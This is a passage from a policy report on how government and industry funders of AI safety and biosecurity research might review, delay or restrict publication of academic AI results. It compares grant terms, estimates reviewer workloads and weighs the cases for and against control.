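The confidentiality terms require the grantee to protect only confidential information "belonging to the Authority", meaning DSIT. The definition of confidential information includes "any information developed by the Parties" during the project, which covers every result, but the results belong to the grantee. A team that measures how often a model deceives its users should therefore be free to publish the figures, but not an unreleased test that AISI lent it for the measurements.

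It is less clear what happens when both sides contribute. AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who helps refine the proposal and typically speaks to the team monthly once the work begins. If the sponsor suggested the experiment that produced a worrying result, DSIT could argue that some of the information was its own.

No other standard term requires a grantee to get a paper approved. The grant can pay for publishing and publicising results, and for researchers to advise ministers or give evidence to Parliament. Scientists had feared that the 2016 lobbying clause would stop grants paying for this advice and evidence.

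DSIT may not have thought much about publication when it drafted these terms. The agreement defines "Publication" as announcements and publicity about the project, but no clause uses the term. In a margin note still visible in the posted file, a civil servant asks whether the section on defaults needs changing. DSIT seems to have adapted a general government template, so the missing approval clause is weak evidence that it chose openness.

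Grantees must also obey the export control laws of the countries where they are registered and operate. The law already requires this, but the agreement also lets DSIT stop payments or demand its money back after a breach. Much AI safety research has a practical aim, so Britain's exemption for basic science might not cover it. A team working with technology on a control list could then need a licence to send its results abroad.

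Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason on 30 working days' notice, or about six weeks. The general terms allowed three months, but DSIT shortened this in the covering letter. If a dispute over a paper ended the agreement, the grantee would lose the rest of the money but keep the results and the right to publish them. Losing the money could still hurt a small team, since DSIT will not pay the costs of dismissing staff.

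One clause could penalise publication more directly by letting DSIT treat it as a default if an employee of the institution "brings the Authority into disrepute" during the funding period. The clause is presumably meant for scandals, but a study showing that AISI's tests were unreliable might also embarrass the department. A grantee also needs DSIT's consent before accepting other funding for the same project, which makes it harder to line up a second funder in case DSIT objects.

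### Restrictions decided "case by case"

The agreement did not make clear to applicants whether publications would need approval, so they asked at a webinar in August 2025. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) records the reply that any restrictions would be decided "on a case-by-case basis, depending on the funding source and project type", and that applicants who expected to publish should check with their research sponsor. The answer to a similar question was that researchers should clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results.

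AISI did not explain what kind of project would face a restriction, how long a review might take or who would decide. It posted the answers on August 13, the last day for questions, so applicants could not use the same process to ask about these points. It also told applicants that the funding agreement was typically not negotiable.

The answer may be vague because several partners finance the Alignment Project and each may use its own agreement. Some companies that apply will receive venture capital instead of a grant, and their investors may want to protect commercial secrets. AISI may have been thinking mainly of these companies and not of dangerous findings. But it did not say so, and a university team could reasonably conclude that the answer applies to it.

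DSIT could add a restriction through the funding letter for a particular project, which overrides the standard terms. DSIT used the letter to shorten the notice period, and the NSF similarly used an award letter for Leonard Adleman's cryptography grant in 1980. The question-and-answer document is not part of the agreement, so a grantee whose letter doesn't mention publication apparently has no duty to wait for permission.

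Most grantees will probably ask and wait for an answer, since the sponsor already sees the work every month and DSIT can end the grant in six weeks. DSIT would find it easier to defend a restriction in a signed letter than one a sponsor requested later, because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires limits on expression to be clear in advance.

Each grantee agrees that DSIT may publish the signed agreement with confidential parts removed. If DSIT did this for every project, outsiders could count how often it restricts publication. The publication terms of AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which awards up to £200,000 per project, are no clearer, because AISI's *Grants* leaves recipients' duties to the funding agreement and does not mention publication.

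### A board that reviewed a trial's results

The clearest recent case of prepublication review in AI research involved private funding. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety. Executives from those four companies and from Amazon and Meta sit on its board, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025).

In June 2025 the Forum announced that it and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, were funding a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices do advanced biology. The Forum promised in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review all the results, and that this review would determine whether and when they were released.

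Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published this trial as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The design and funders are the same, except that the paper lists a third funder, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. About half could use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance, but the AI group got somewhat further on most individual steps.

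Hong and colleagues report that the advisory board assessed the ethical risks of publishing and "authorized publication", but they do not say whether it asked for cuts, changes or delay. They describe several changes of their own, such as lowering the standard for success in one task before they knew which group each participant belonged to, and attribute none of them to the board.

The last laboratory session was on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026. The gap of 180 days is three times the 60 days the NSF allowed itself under Adleman's clause. But the researchers also had to analyse the data and write the paper in that time, so the review may have taken only a small part of it.

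The board was also less independent than the announcement implied. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, names ten members. One is Chris Meserole, who had signed the Forum's *US AISI Chem Bio RFI Response* (2024) as its executive director. An employee of the AI companies' association therefore helped decide whether the public could read a study of those companies' products. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design or running of the trial, but the board had authority over the study's release.

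There is no sign that anyone misused this position, but the board's decision was easy because the main result was reassuring and the paper contained no recipe. If AI had tripled the novices' success rate, the biosecurity experts might have wanted to withhold details, and the companies might have had their own reasons to delay publication. A board that held back only alarming results would falsely reassure the public, even if it had a good reason each time.

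It would have been hard to withhold this trial's results unnoticed, because the Forum had announced the trial before there were any results and the researchers had registered their main outcome before the participants started. Funders who want the power to withhold findings could require both steps in every grant, so that outsiders at least know which results are missing.

### What the Forum expects its grantees to plan for

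Some of the Forum's other projects show how to publish part of a sensitive study. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, used money from the Forum's AI Safety Fund to write a 322-question test of how well AI models can help with practical virology problems. Safety teams, regulators and academics working on the subject can get the questions. A second test, with about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, was waiting for an "information hazard review" in June 2025.

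HHS failed to arrange this kind of selective sharing for the bird flu papers in 2012. Selective sharing is easier with a test of an AI model, because readers can learn from the model's score without seeing the questions, whereas other scientists mainly needed the methods from the bird flu papers.

The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations of a biology evaluation, but keeping detailed methods and fully worked-out threat scenarios within "trusted networks". Under this guidance, even a main finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat. The novice trial's paper arguably contains more detail than the guidance recommends, perhaps because the tasks were harmless in themselves.

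The AI Safety Fund puts more of the burden on grant applicants. In *Biosecurity AI Research* (2024), a call for proposals for grants of $350,000 to $600,000, the fund asked for a protocol for "identifying and managing security-sensitive findings", including unexpected ones. Applicants had to favour open release and justify any limits on access. The protocol resembles the risk mitigation plans that the NIH required for dangerous pathogens, but AI researchers have no list of agents to help them recognise a sensitive result.

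The fund also limited the danger by restricting awards to research on deployed models, which the public could already use. The Forum announced this restriction in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024) and promised to make the outcomes public. A grantee could still discover a new way to misuse a released model, but would be less likely to reveal what an unreleased one could do.

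Companies and philanthropies both pay into the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million. Its philanthropic donors include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, so a researcher may receive a foundation's money on terms set by the fund. In 2024, when an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund, its stated policy was to be independent of its donors and not to reject applicants for criticising them. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the money directly since, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In December 2025 the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total.

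### Conditions on model access and computing credits

AI researchers often need computing time or access to a company's models more than cash. A company can attach terms to these, as a funder does to a grant, and cut off researchers who break them.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, provides safety researchers with up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. Its *Safety Research Grants* also offers up to six months of model access and support, with scheduled check-ins. Under its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), researchers own their work, and the company encourages them to publish it under an open licence. But they must first send the company a copy of any work that uses its materials or "references us", and wait for written approval. The terms set no deadline for an answer and list no grounds for refusal.

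This clause covers almost everything a recipient is likely to write. The grant consists of credits for the company's own service, so most of the papers it funds will draw on company materials. Even a paper that didn't would normally have to name the company when acknowledging its funding, and the wording of that acknowledgement also needs approval. The company's *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) attaches the same clause to cash grants of $100,000.

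The clause that Stanford defeated in 1991 at least had time limits and stated grounds, but Stanford relied on the First Amendment, which a researcher can't use against a company. The best defence is to negotiate, and Thinking Machines Lab accepts that a separate agreement with a university would override its standard terms. An American university could ask for a short review with a narrow purpose, partly to protect its fundamental research exclusion.

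The terms do not mention dangerous findings, and the company probably wants the power to block papers mainly to protect its secrets and reputation. But it could also use that power to stop a paper about a serious flaw in its own models. Disputes go to confidential arbitration, so outsiders might never learn that it had blocked a paper.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) were gentler. They described the research as meant for release and contained no approval clause. OpenAI could end its support immediately if a project exposed anyone to a risk of harm, but the researcher could still publish. The terms were stricter about who could take part. They excluded nationals of any country under an American embargo, even those living elsewhere, such as an Iranian student in Toronto. Thinking Machines Lab excludes people located in embargoed countries, but not their citizens elsewhere.

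Some safety research depends on access that ordinary customers can't buy. The novice trial needed models without safety filters, and SecureBio has tested a pre-release model with its biological content filters turned off during the assessment. Researchers need the developer's cooperation for such work, and the developer can refuse to grant access again after an unwelcome report.

The published terms of these schemes compare as follows:

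| Scheme | Who reviews results before publication | What the funder can do about a finished paper |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project standard agreement, DSIT | Nobody, unless the project's letter adds a review | End the grant on 30 working days' notice |
| Novice biology trial, Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio | An advisory board that included both funders | The board decides whether and when to release it |
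| 2024 biosecurity call, AI Safety Fund | Depends on the applicant's own plan | Not set out in the call |
| Safety research credits, Thinking Machines Lab | The company, if the paper uses its materials or names it | Withhold approval, with no deadline |
| Cybersecurity grants of 2023, OpenAI | Nobody | End support if there is a risk of harm |

### Government money and computers in the United States

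American agencies' general terms apply to AI as they do to other fields. The NSF's rules on classifiable results and public deposit of papers cover its AI grants, and an AI team working for DARPA may be subject to the Defense Department's disclosure clause. The July 2026 biology policy adds little for teams that do only computational work.

One Energy Department condition encourages publication. The department has long given scientists free time on its supercomputers, which are among the world's most powerful, for research they intend to publish, while charging the full cost to users who want to keep their results private. This suits a chemist with a paper to write or a company with a product to protect, but not a team that uses the free time to study an AI model, finds something dangerous and decides that nobody should publish it.

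## How far funders could control academic AI results

Funders of academic AI research have less control over their field than the Atomic Energy Commission had over nuclear physics. Companies build nearly all the leading systems, and a university team can often get useful results with one server and a model that anyone can download.

### Who builds the models and who writes the papers

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies and universities built another five together, and a university built one alone. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that picks models by hand for their influence or performance, so it leaves out most of what universities build.

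Universities still write most AI papers. Of the 2024 papers whose authors' employers are known, 68% came from universities and 11% from industry. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 but six of the top 100 from 2024, perhaps because they now publish less of their best work.

One country's funders would reach only a small part of this literature. About 7% of the 2024 papers had American authors and 18% had Chinese ones, but 39% had no country listed in the database. If those papers are distributed like the rest, the American share is about 12%. Roughly half of American AI papers come from universities, so a clause in every American academic's grant would cover about 6% of the world's AI papers. The actual share would be lower because some academics have no federal funding. There seem to be no good figures on who funds academic AI research, or on how much of it depends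 on companies' models and computing.

The way companies release their models gives a rough idea of how much academics depend on them. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model running on the company's computers. They kept the training code private for 80 of the 95. An academic who studies a model through an API can work on it only as long as the company allows. But the second most common arrangement was to let anyone download, modify and share the model, and a team using one of these models needs nobody's permission.

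Researchers can also develop training methods with little computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Barnett's 2025 study of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, roughly the contents of one server. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Testing whether an idea still works in a very large model takes far more computing power, and many ideas fail at that stage. Government conditions on the use of a national supercomputer could therefore have some effect, but they would give the government little control over a student developing a method on a single server.

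### Reviewer hours under a sixty-day rule

A government that wanted to screen every machine-learning paper before publication, with sixty days to object as the NSF had under Leonard Adleman's award, would have had about 196,000 papers from 2024 to review, by Stanford HAI's count. Output has since grown quickly. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that researchers submitted 40,363 papers in all fields in September 2026 to arXiv, a website where they post work before journals print it. The figure for September 2024 was 20,569.

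If machine-learning papers have also doubled, there are now about 390,000 a year. This estimate could be too low, because submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years (Avasthi 2026). It could also be too high, because Stanford HAI's count of AI papers rose by only 6% in 2024.

The remaining assumptions are guesses:

- One qualified reader spends 30 minutes on each paper, deciding whether it needs a closer look.
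- 2% of papers do, and two specialists spend six hours each on these.
- A full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year.

The first reading takes 390,000 × 0.5 = 195,000 hours, and the second takes 7,800 × 12 = 93,600 hours. The total is 288,600 hours, or the work of about 180 full-time reviewers. The table also shows what it would take to have two specialists read every paper.

| Papers | Number | Reviewers needed, two-step screening | Reviewers needed, specialists read everything |
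|---|---|---|---|
| All machine-learning papers, worldwide, per year | 390,000 | 180 | 2,925 |
| Papers from American universities, per year | 24,000 | 11 | 180 |
| Cryptography papers the NSA had seen by 1982 | 46 | not needed | a third of one |

Eleven reviewers would cost a government very little, and even 180 would be affordable. If the first reading took an hour instead of half an hour, American universities would need about 19 reviewers. So the number of papers doesn't rule out screening, at least for one country's academics. The deadline, the error rate and the shortage of competent reviewers are harder problems.

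Papers arrive unevenly through the year because many authors write for the same few conference deadlines. If a third of the American papers came in during two months, reviewing them would take about 5,900 hours, and eleven reviewers could supply about 2,900. About half the papers would reach the sixty-day limit unread. The government could allow their publication, as the NSF's clause did, or hold them and make the authors miss their conferences.

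The readers would also make mistakes. Suppose one paper in a thousand is dangerous, or 24 American papers a year, and the first reading catches four-fifths of them. About 19 of the 480 papers sent for close review would then be dangerous. The specialists would hold up 24 harmless papers for each dangerous one, and five dangerous papers would be published without close review.

Scher suggests that automated classifiers could speed up prepublication review. If software did all the first readings, the American papers would need fewer than four full-time reviewers. But like human reviewers, the classifier would have trouble recognising a danger that nobody has described before, and authors could learn to word their papers to pass.

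AI also makes it easy to produce more papers than anyone planned for. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one night, on October 6, 2026, according to *Open No More* (2026) on *Computational Complexity*, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Reviewing them at twelve hours each would occupy five people for a year, and no grant condition applied to the manuscripts.

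### Who could judge the papers

The NSA could review cryptography quickly because its staff usually knew more than the academics did. In AI, the people who know more than academics mostly work for companies. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced AI, and a government would have to hire its reviewers from among them. Borrowing them from companies would let one firm's employees read a rival's unpublished work, or delay a paper that criticised their own products.

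Reviewers without inside knowledge could not tell whether a result was new to the companies. A government reviewer who read only academic papers might hold back a training method that several companies had been using for a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how little outsiders can see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

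### The case for control

Better methods make AI models more capable even with the same amount of computing. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though computing was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which has an interest in how governments measure AI but has data that outsiders lack. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, so a developer could match last year's result with about a sixth of the computing.

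Some of these gains come from public research. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published recipe and public training data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better recipes cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7, and better data cut it by a factor of 12. Open research has therefore greatly reduced the computing needed to build AI, at least at this small scale. But most of the reduction came from text datasets, which developers post as downloadable files, so a funder that reviewed only manuscripts would miss them.

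A delay would matter more if it kept followers from catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the computing needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. MIRI employs Scher and favours an international halt to superintelligence development. At the estimated rates, delaying every advance by sixty days would leave a follower needing 1.6 to 2 times as much computing as otherwise. The real effect of a grant condition would be much smaller, because followers also learn from things other than papers.

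A second argument concerns misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, sets out a way to judge whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. Under their test, a publication adds to the danger if attackers could not have found the result themselves and have the skill and resources to use it. It adds to safety if defenders did not already know of the problem and there is a remedy they can put in place cheaply.

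AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication largely from computer security, where openness often works well because a programmer can usually fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Many misuses of AI instead exploit social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used generated speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left out the general benefits of open science, so their conclusion was not a full case for secrecy.

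They also argued that a paper most helps people who can use its result but could not have discovered it. AI has probably changed who these people are since 2020, because a good model can help a beginner follow a difficult paper and an expert manage without it. Their test would then favour withholding detailed instructions more often and general insights less often.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reaches similar conclusions for biology. It suggests that openness may not favour defenders against biological risks, and that unconditional scientific transparency may no longer be viable. The paper proposes several levels of access, so that scientists could collaborate widely without giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities.

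### The case against control

Outsiders need open research to check what companies say about their systems. Stanford HAI warns that growing secrecy around training code makes it harder for researchers to reproduce results, audit development and confirm safety claims. If funders restricted academic papers too, they would close the part of the field that outsiders can still examine. Funders worried about dangerous AI also have a practical reason to keep safety research open, because they want companies to adopt the findings.

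Dangerous AI research is also hard to define, because defensive work can help attackers. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to learn how to detect such articles. When the team filtered Grover's output through its own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Anyone with the detector could use it the same way to choose convincing fakes. The detector was both a safety tool and an aid to evasion, so a reviewer would have difficulty classifying a paper on it.

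A method that makes training cheaper causes the same difficulty, because it helps universities study large models and helps everyone else build them. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on AI research but deliberately leaves open which research governments should restrict. Scher also warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Such misuse would be easier for a reviewer with a vague list and the power to delay publication.

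Restricted work can also move to other funders, employers or countries. American stem cell researchers who lost federal support partly replaced it with private money, and AI researchers have many more companies to turn to. A machine-learning student who disliked a publication clause could take a job in industry. The company might then keep the result secret, which a security official might welcome, but the company would still have it. The work could also be done abroad, since Chinese authors already write more than twice as many AI papers as American ones. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and new limits on publishing would be unlikely to encourage more to come.

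Recent events have most strengthened the objection that others will soon find the same result. For decades, computer scientists assumed that 3-SAT, the basic problem of whether a logical formula can be true, takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Much of what they believed about other problems depended on this assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported on October 28 that Anthropic had since released its own refutation and that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof.

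Only Anthropic's proof is evidence of rediscovery. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company dated its model's discovery of the main algorithm to October 16, ten days before OpenAI published. The two simpler proofs came after OpenAI's paper, so they show how quickly experts can absorb and improve a published result. If a grant condition had delayed a university's version of the proof for sixty days from mid-October, OpenAI would still have published the result, and the university would have lost the credit.

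Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also both proved VP ≠ VNP, another major conjecture about the difficulty of computation. It also reports that OpenAI published a much faster way to multiply large tables of numbers in early October, then proved before the end of November that this speed was the best possible. A paper proposing a small improvement to the October method could have become obsolete while it was still waiting for approval.

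These examples have limits. Two leading companies with similar models found the same proofs, but a criminal group or a small state might not have been able to. People also notice the results that two teams find and hear nothing about those that only one has found. Mathematics needs no large experiments, so a proof may be easier to rediscover than a training method that works only at scale. Still, AI results are usually easy to check once somebody suspects them. German scientists who measured carbon wrongly in 1940 did not learn of their mistake, whereas a programmer who guesses at an unpublished algorithm can run it and see whether it works.

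Shevlane and Dafoe thought that researchers should not excuse a risky publication because somebody else would soon publish the same thing, but should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for an individual scientist, because if everyone relied on the excuse, nobody would ever hold anything back. It works less well for a funder, which can decide only for its own grantees and has to take account of what everyone else will do.

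### Narrower conditions

A funder could list a few hazardous subjects in the award and review only papers on those. If the list covered one in 200 AI papers from American universities, there would be about 120 to review each year. Having two specialists spend six hours each on every paper would take 1,440 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job and closer to the workload the NSA handled when it reviewed cryptography papers.

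*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) offers a model for controlling newly created data about dangerous pathogens that AI systems could learn from. It proposes rules clear enough to leave little room for local judgement, and criticises biology policies that ask scientists what they "reasonably anticipated". It also warns that institutions are poor judges of their own research and that scientists find it hard to appeal their institutions' decisions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise recommends aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions instead of whole fields, while allowing proportionate limits on the release of exceptionally dangerous procedures.

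A list of this kind could cover work that the July 2026 biology policy leaves out, such as designing a new virus entirely on a computer. It would miss surprise results on subjects nobody thought to list, as with the Australian mousepox virus. A power to refuse publication would also bring the usual legal risks. For biology, a control at a later stage, when someone orders synthetic DNA, may do more. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called on lawmakers to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records. Such a rule would apply to a dangerous design regardless of who funded it or where it appeared.

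Grantees could send the funder a copy of certain papers when submitting them to a journal or conference, as MIT did with its cryptography results. The funder could comment but not block publication. This is probably lawful and puts little burden on authors.

Requiring notice before publication helps only if someone can act on it in time. A team that finds a way round the safeguards on a model offered through an API can warn its developer, who can change the model for every user. Computer security researchers often give software makers about a month to fix a flaw before publishing it. A warning helps much less when people have already downloaded the model, because the developer can't change their copies. A sensible clause would therefore require notice to the developer as well as the funder, and would set a short waiting period only when the developer could use it to fix the problem.

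A team could stage its release by publishing its paper at once and holding back the code, the training data or the finished model. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that each of these helps different people. A skilled group can rebuild the code from a good paper, so publishing the code mainly helps less skilled users. The finished model matters most to people who can't afford to train one.

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It published the research but withheld the larger versions for several months. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. Their replication was a fair criticism of the delay, though most people who might have misused GPT-2 could not have replicated it themselves.

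If MIRI's estimate is right, such delays now gain less time, because the cost of copying a model falls so quickly. Staged release still needs far fewer reviewers than reading manuscripts, and the funder can state the dates in the award, so researchers know what they can publish and when. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* goes further, proposing to tie access to control over computing, since algorithms and data are easy to copy. That could work for AI systems that do research on their own, which need a great deal of computing, but it would do little to restrict the half of the innovations in Barnett's study that needed fewer than eight chips.
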